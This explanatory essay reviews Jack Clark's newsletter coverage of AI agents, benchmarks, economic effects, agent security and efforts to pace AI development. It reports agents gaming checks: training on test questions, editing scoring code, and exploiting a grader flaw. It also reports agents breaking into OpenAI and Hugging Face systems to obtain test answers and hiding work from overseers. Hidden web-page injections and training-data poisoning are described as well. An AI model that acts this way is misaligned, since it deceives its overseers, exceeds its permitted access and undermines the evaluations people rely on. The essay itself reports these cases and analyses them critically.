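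Clark writes that on PostTrainBench, which tests how well AI agents train models, agents achieve about half the improvement that human teams do. The untrained models score 7.5% and the human-trained versions score 51.1%, so agents at 25% to 28% have made 40% to 47% of the human gain. Clark had reported in issue 449 that some agents cheated by training on the test questions, that one edited the scoring code, and that Claude downloaded a finished model instead of training one. More capable agents seemed better at finding such shortcuts. His discussion of the benchmark in issue 455 doesn't mention the cheating.

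### From benchmark tasks to research

In follow-up work, METR judged agents' work as a whole instead of scoring it automatically, and found that the agents did substantially worse. METR also notes that most jobs involve other people and have goals that no program can score.

Longer time horizons do not translate directly into automation either. METR's January note points out that an agent that needs help half as often will probably fail in more complex ways, which take a person longer to fix. To work out how much agents speed up research, METR would need to know how long people spend writing instructions, waiting, checking output and writing code themselves. Screen recordings or logs from a coding tool could supply this data. Clark's essay includes no such data and relies on benchmark scores and what he sees among engineers and researchers.

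Clark makes more cautious claims about the present than about 2028. He thinks AI can already automate much, perhaps all, of AI engineering, but he wrote in May that it was not yet clear how much of AI research it could automate. If his forecast fails, he expects the failure to reveal a basic flaw in the current approach to AI that people would need new inventions to overcome.

FrontierML, which Clark covered in issue 481, falls between a narrow benchmark and a real research job. It has 21 machine learning tasks, and each agent gets 12 hours on an ordinary computer, a few sample answers and a budget for computing power and data. The agent chooses its own method and submits a working model, which the researchers test on hidden examples that differ from the samples.

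| | With $10 | With $200 |
|---|---|---|
| Human researcher | 56.0 | 66.1 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 45.4 | 58.8 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 25.5 | 29.6 |

These figures, which Clark calls "boosts", make more sense as average scores at each budget. Raising the budget from $10 to $200 added 13.4 points to Opus 5.5's score, 10.1 to the human's and 4.1 to that of Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight model. The human was ahead at equal budgets, but Opus 5.5 with $200 did slightly better than the human with $10, so a larger budget can make up for some lack of skill.

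Clark wrote in the headline that AI systems were getting good at "sub-contracting". But the agents he described bought computing power and data and then did the work themselves. He predicted that AI systems would go on to hire other AI systems to do part of the work.

An AI system doing research alone would also have to judge its own results, and issue 482 covers a test of this called SciResearch-Eval, from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California. The agent has to measure how a material conducts and stores heat. It gets one completed experiment, designs up to four more, and fits the data with a simulator. It reports each property with a 95% interval, a range that should contain the true value 95% of the time. The scoring rewards ranges that are narrow and correct, so an agent cannot do well by guessing confidently or by giving a range too wide to be useful.

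The task is difficult because the simulator may be wrong and the agent isn't told. The simulator may leave out physical details, such as heat escaping through the sides or a glued joint inside the sample. An agent that relies on it anyway will report a precise but false answer. When the simulator left out real physics, only GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 were reliable at their default settings. They checked where the simulator matched the measurements and relied on it only there. The Claude 5.5 models did this reliably only at their highest reasoning setting, and older and open-weight models failed at every setting.

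Clark concluded that "real scientists are careful, and so are powerful models", which is a broad claim to base on one laboratory problem. In the heating experiment, an agent can compare the simulator with a measurement, but it could not use a measurement to check whether a research project addressed the right question.

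## What did Clark say agents would mean for work and for safety?

Clark has long expected people to build and use agents because agents are useful. In 2023 he said this would make a ban hard to enforce. By 2026 he was relying on agents himself and calling for rules for AI and the companies that build it.

### Bengio's proposal to build advisers

In issue 329, Clark covered Yoshua Bengio's proposal for "AI scientists" that would only form theories and answer questions. Bengio worries that even agents with harmless goals could adopt harmful subgoals. For example, a system told to raise a company's profits might deceive customers to do so. An AI scientist could still describe that plan, but a person would have to carry it out.

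Clark thought the idea was "nice" but hard to enforce, given how useful agents could be in business and war. Stopping people from building them would take far more coordination between countries than existed at the time. Bengio was more hopeful and expected that rules for AI's short-term risks would prepare governments for the long-term ones.

Bengio has since developed the proposal in a way that partly answers Clark. In 2025 he launched LawZero, a non-profit that works on what he calls Scientist AI. One intended use is as a guardrail that would estimate the chance that an agent's next action causes harm and block the action if that chance is too high. This wouldn't require anyone to stop building agents, but developers would still need a reason to install the guardrail.

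Enforcement was still a problem in September 2026, when Clark's *Import AI 473* covered a research agenda for controlling the pace of AI development. The researchers point out that only one party at a time can use a given chip or an hour of a researcher's work, so governments can monitor, tax or redirect these resources. Trained models and training methods are very hard to control because anyone can copy them easily. By this reasoning, a limit on training new models would be easier to enforce than a ban on agents, because anyone with a capable model can turn it into an agent by adding a scaffold.

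### Clark's own agents

In the January 2026 essay in issue 441, Clark describes how he started several research agents from a coffee shop before a dawn hike. When he got back into phone range, they had written reports on trends in AI scores, the price of solar panels, and the forces for and against putting seat belts in cars. He estimates that each report would have taken him about a week.

Clark wrote that the agents were "multiplying me significantly", but they also made him uneasy. While playing with his toddler, he felt guilty that he hadn't given an AI system something to do. He planned to build "lieutenant agents" to hand out tasks while he slept.

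He called the implications "vast" for inequality and for an economy in which everyone's labour suddenly multiplies, but he did not say who would gain. People who can afford many agents and know how to direct them could pull ahead. Cheap agents could also give small firms research help that once only large firms could afford. The essay has no evidence on which effect would be larger.

Clark has summarised research papers for almost a decade, so he is a good judge of how long such reports take. His account shows that agents could save one expert a lot of time, but not how much they would save a typical worker. He chose the tasks, he knows how to read research critically, and his employer sells agents. He also doesn't say how long he spent checking the reports or how many mistakes he found.

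### The cost of checking

*Some Simple Economics of AGI*, a paper by researchers at MIT, Washington University and UCLA, is mainly about checking the work AI does. Clark (2026) covered it in *Import AI 447* on 2 March. In the researchers' model, the cost of automating a task falls exponentially, while the cost of verifying the result depends on scarce human attention.

Suppose an agent drafts a report in ten minutes and an expert needs four hours to check it. The expert can check two reports in an eight-hour day, however fast the agent is. Using more agents would only increase the number of unchecked reports.

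If companies use the unchecked work anyway, the researchers expect a "Hollow Economy", in which measured output rises while the work gets further and further from what people wanted. They recommend tools that summarise agents' behaviour for experts, and simulated practice for junior staff who lose the entry-level work that would have trained them. They also want systems to fall back on safe behaviour when human oversight fails.

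Clark wondered if the paper was "theory slop", because parts of it read to him like AI-generated text and some of the economics seemed to be there for show. He still agreed that society has to choose to prepare for powerful AI, and he took the need for verification seriously.

In a speech to the International Monetary Fund in October 2026, Clark said that Anthropic's researchers now produce almost ten times as much code as they did in the company's first four years. Measures of output like this can mislead, because the amount of code doesn't show how much of it was useful or how carefully anyone checked it.

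Agents do especially well when their work is easy to check. In *Import AI 453* (13 April 2026), Clark (2026) covered MirrorCode, a benchmark from METR and Epoch AI. The agent can run a program but cannot see its source code, and it has to write a new program that behaves in exactly the same way. Claude Opus 4.6 rebuilt a biology toolkit of about 16,000 lines, which METR and Epoch AI guessed would take an engineer 2 to 17 weeks without AI. In the benchmark's full release, which Clark (2026) covered in *Import AI 466* (27 July 2026), Opus 4.7 took 14 hours and $251 to complete a task with the same estimated human time.

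Clark concluded in April that AI was already as good as a "fulltime sophisticated employee" for some tasks. He also noted that MirrorCode gives agents unusual help. An agent can run the original program at any time to see the right output, while an employee with a vague request from a client has no way to look up the right answer.

### Jobs, growth and profits

The Remote Labor Index, from the Center for AI Safety and Scale Labs, is closer to ordinary paid work. It tests AI systems on whole freelance projects, such as changing the stone in a 3D model of a ring or making a one-minute animated advertisement. In issue 464 (July 2026), Clark reported that the best success rate had risen from 2.5% in October 2025 to 16.1%.

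Clark accepted that people would adapt and invent new kinds of work. But he bet that AI systems would gain economically useful skills faster than people could find new advantages over them. He expected organisations with few or no staff to take over "chunks of the economy".

His figures for economic growth are less dramatic than this language suggests. In an earlier podcast interview, Conversations with Tyler's *Jack Clark on AI's Uneven Impact (Ep. 242)*, he predicted growth of 3–5%, well below the 20–30% that some optimists expect. In the IMF speech, he said that US output could reach $44 trillion by 2030 if AI systems can do a broad range of tasks alone and spread quickly. US output was roughly $30 trillion in 2025, so this would take growth of 7% to 8% a year. Clark did not say whether the figure includes inflation. If it does, and inflation runs at 2% to 3%, real growth would be around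 5%, at the top of his earlier range.

By late 2026, few employees used AI every day, so few were working the way Clark described in January. *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (Gallup, 2026) found that 53% of US employees used AI at work at least a few times a year and 16% used it daily. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, the share of companies reporting any effect from AI on operating profit was flat at 37%.

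The profit figure fits the idea that checking limits the gains, but there are other possible reasons. In issue 443 (2 February 2026), Clark covered a review by Alex Imas, an economist at the University of Chicago. Imas found that studies of individual tasks showed productivity gains from modest to over 50%, but that these gains were not yet clear in national figures. Workers may choose the wrong model or use it for the wrong tasks. Work that AI can't do may hold up the rest of a job, and companies may lose output at first while they reorganise. Both Imas and Clark expected the national figures to improve soon.

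### Agents on a shared internet

In 2026 Clark wrote more about what happens when agents meet other agents, and people who want to mislead them. In issue 441, he covered Poison Fountain, a project in which activists who see machine intelligence as a threat to humanity offer subtly false text to the programs that collect training data, hoping to damage future models. Clark gave no evidence that they had succeeded. He took the project as a sign that the internet would become a "predator-prey ecology" of people, agents and data collectors, in which some try to make the environment hostile to others.

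Clark's larger example was Moltbook, a social network for agents. Many of its users ran OpenClaw, software that gives an agent access to everything on a person's computer. In issue 443, Clark called the site a "wright brothers demo" because it brought together tens of thousands of agents in messy, real conditions. The posts included cryptocurrency scams, warnings about security flaws in OpenClaw, and reflections on switching underlying models.

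Clark was more concerned that agents might later pay each other, offer people money for tasks, or leave messages that influence newcomers. He thought people would need "translation agents" to understand agents' conversations, and ways to make sure the translators stayed loyal to them.

A reader commented on Clark's Substack page that people could post on Moltbook too, since anyone who runs an agent has its login details on their own machine. This makes the strangest posts weaker evidence of what agents do when left alone. It matters less for Clark's forecast, because agents can pick up ideas or instructions from a shared site no matter who wrote them.

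A study in issue 447 gives better evidence, because the researchers set up the agents themselves. Twenty researchers spent a couple of weeks trying to mislead agents that had email, chat and broad control of a computer. The agents mostly obeyed strangers whose requests did not look harmful. One agent could not delete an email containing a stranger's secret, so it deleted its own email set-up to protect the secret. Two others exchanged messages for at least nine days after a user told each to reply to the other. Clark compared the agents' reliability to that of language models in about 2020.

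In issue 453, Clark covered *AI Agent Traps*, a Google DeepMind paper that sorts attacks on agents by their target. An attacker can target an agent's perception, reasoning, memory, actions, or interactions with other agents, or the person supervising it. For example, a web page can contain instructions that an agent reads but a human visitor never sees.

Clark compared agents to his toddler, who is safe with family but would believe almost anything a stranger said. Unlike a toddler, an agent often has its user's passwords. The DeepMind researchers recommend more robust models, standards for marking websites as safe for agents, and laws against sites that target them. Clark concluded that AI safety was "about to be ecosystem safety", since a developer cannot secure an agent without also securing the places where it works.

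### Drexler's institutions

In *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, which Clark covered in issue 441, nanotechnology pioneer Eric Drexler proposes a more orderly way to use many AI systems. He argues that AI is a collection of models in many roles, rather than the single creature people imagine, and that people can organise it much as they organise institutions. Institutions can complete a Moon mission, for example, even though no single person understands every part of it.

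In Drexler's scheme, competing AI systems draft plans. People choose among the plans, with help from other systems that point out problems and trade-offs. Specialised systems, each with limited authority and resources, then carry out separate tasks, and people use the results to revise the plan.

Clark found much of this sensible and called building such institutions one of the best defences against people losing control over their future. But the scheme works only if the systems stay within their limits, because dividing a job among many systems offers little protection if they can cooperate outside the approved channels.

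### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke through such limits. In issue 466, Clark reported the company's first account, in which GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger, unreleased model attacked OpenAI's research environment and Hugging Face's systems to find the answers to a cybersecurity test. For the test, OpenAI had made both models less likely to refuse cybersecurity tasks. Clark called the incident a "warning kaboom" and credited the AI safety writers who had predicted this kind of behaviour for years.

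His interpretation changed as more details came out. In issue 468, in August, he focused on how the agents had communicated with each other. He stressed that they had kept doing whatever helped with the task and had not set out to betray anyone. He also repeated the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's accusation that OpenAI had continued to train the same model afterwards. Clark said he had no inside knowledge and urged OpenAI to explain what it had done.

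In issue 471, on 31 August, Clark described hundreds of agents that had worked as a collective, some sacrificing themselves for the group. He wrote that his worry about people losing a conflict with machines "just went up a lot". He also quoted Ajeya Cotra of METR, who felt the incident was more than halfway to a full AI takeover.

Clark argued that AI systems are faster than people and better at coordinating. In issue 475, he covered a later analysis that gives reason to doubt the second claim. The researcher Toby Ord found that four agents working together needed about twice as many tokens as one agent to get the same result. Using ten times as many agents helped only as much as giving a single agent three to five times as much computing. Clark noted that teams of people have similar losses. Ord's analysis concerns productivity, though, and doesn't show how willing agents are to act for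 a group.

An experiment in issue 472 (September 2026) shows what an institution for agents might need. Google DeepMind gave 100 agents 71 mathematics problems and told them not to cheat. After they had properly solved 37, one agent found a flaw in the automatic grader, and within 27 minutes the group had used it to get the other 34 marked as solved. About 9% of the agents exploited the flaw readily, and another 5% did so after hesitating. About 24% refused and raised the alarm, while 62% never noticed.

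The agents that raised the alarm achieved little, because nobody was watching the channel for complaints. The DeepMind researchers recommend shared channels that people can inspect, along with ways to settle disputes and penalise cheating. Clark thought that giving agents such channels, and monitoring the channels, might be a key to keeping agents aligned with what people want. Monitoring has limits, however. In other research he had covered, agents sometimes hid unwanted work from the systems overseeing them.

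### Pacing AI

In issue 467, in August 2026, Clark covered a statement signed by about 1,337 employees of leading AI companies, including Anthropic's chief executive. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI research. They wanted companies and countries to have a way to slow down together, since each is under pressure not to slow down alone, but they did not ask for an immediate pause.

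Clark agreed that this was a collective action problem. He wrote that some levels of machine intelligence might be too dangerous to reach yet, and that society might need more time to adapt to each advance.

A week later, he covered *Racing to Ruin*, in which researchers at MIT and Columbia model two companies whose progress raises the risk of a disaster that would wipe out both companies' profits. The companies race until the disaster happens if they have little trust in each other, but two rational companies with high trust are very likely to stop.

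Transparency has a mixed effect in this model. A company that can quickly see whether its rival has stopped is tempted to wait for the rival to go first. Stopping becomes self-enforcing only when detection is fast enough. Clark summarized this as "trust, but verify". A real agreement would be harder because it would involve governments and more than two companies, and they disagree about how large the danger is.

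The research agenda in issue 473 also includes arguments against pacing, namely that a slowdown could delay medical advances, concentrate power, and leave behind rules that are hard to remove. Clark expects some form of pacing anyway, and wants enough research done that governments can use "scalpels" instead of "blunderbusses". In his IMF speech, he urged countries to build laboratories, robots and computing capacity, but to develop AI itself "slowly and deliberately".

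### Whether the warnings serve Anthropic

Critics argue that such warnings help Clark's company. In October 2025, Clark published the essay "Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear" in issue 431. David Sacks, then the White House AI adviser, responded on X by accusing Anthropic of a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture happens when a company shapes rules to suit itself, for example by supporting requirements that large companies can afford but start-ups cannot.

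Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied in a public statement that start-ups were among the company's most important customers. He also pointed out that SB 53, a California AI safety law that Anthropic had supported, spared smaller companies from its main burdens. These points answer the charge about start-ups, but not the broader concern that warnings about powerful AI also advertise the companies that make it.

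Clark has reported some evidence that is awkward for Anthropic. In issue 475, he covered a poll of 2,498 Americans in which 61% said that voluntary safety commitments by AI companies, including his own, were not enough. He warned that the gap between voters and politicians was unstable. In the IMF speech, he named Anthropic among the labs that could lose control of AI research and said the work would probably need rules.

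A commercial motive would not make Clark's warnings false, and OpenAI, a competitor, confirmed the Hugging Face break-in. His policy advice is harder to separate from Anthropic's interests. Limits on the most advanced AI would restrict Anthropic, but they could also protect its lead if they made it harder for other companies to catch up.
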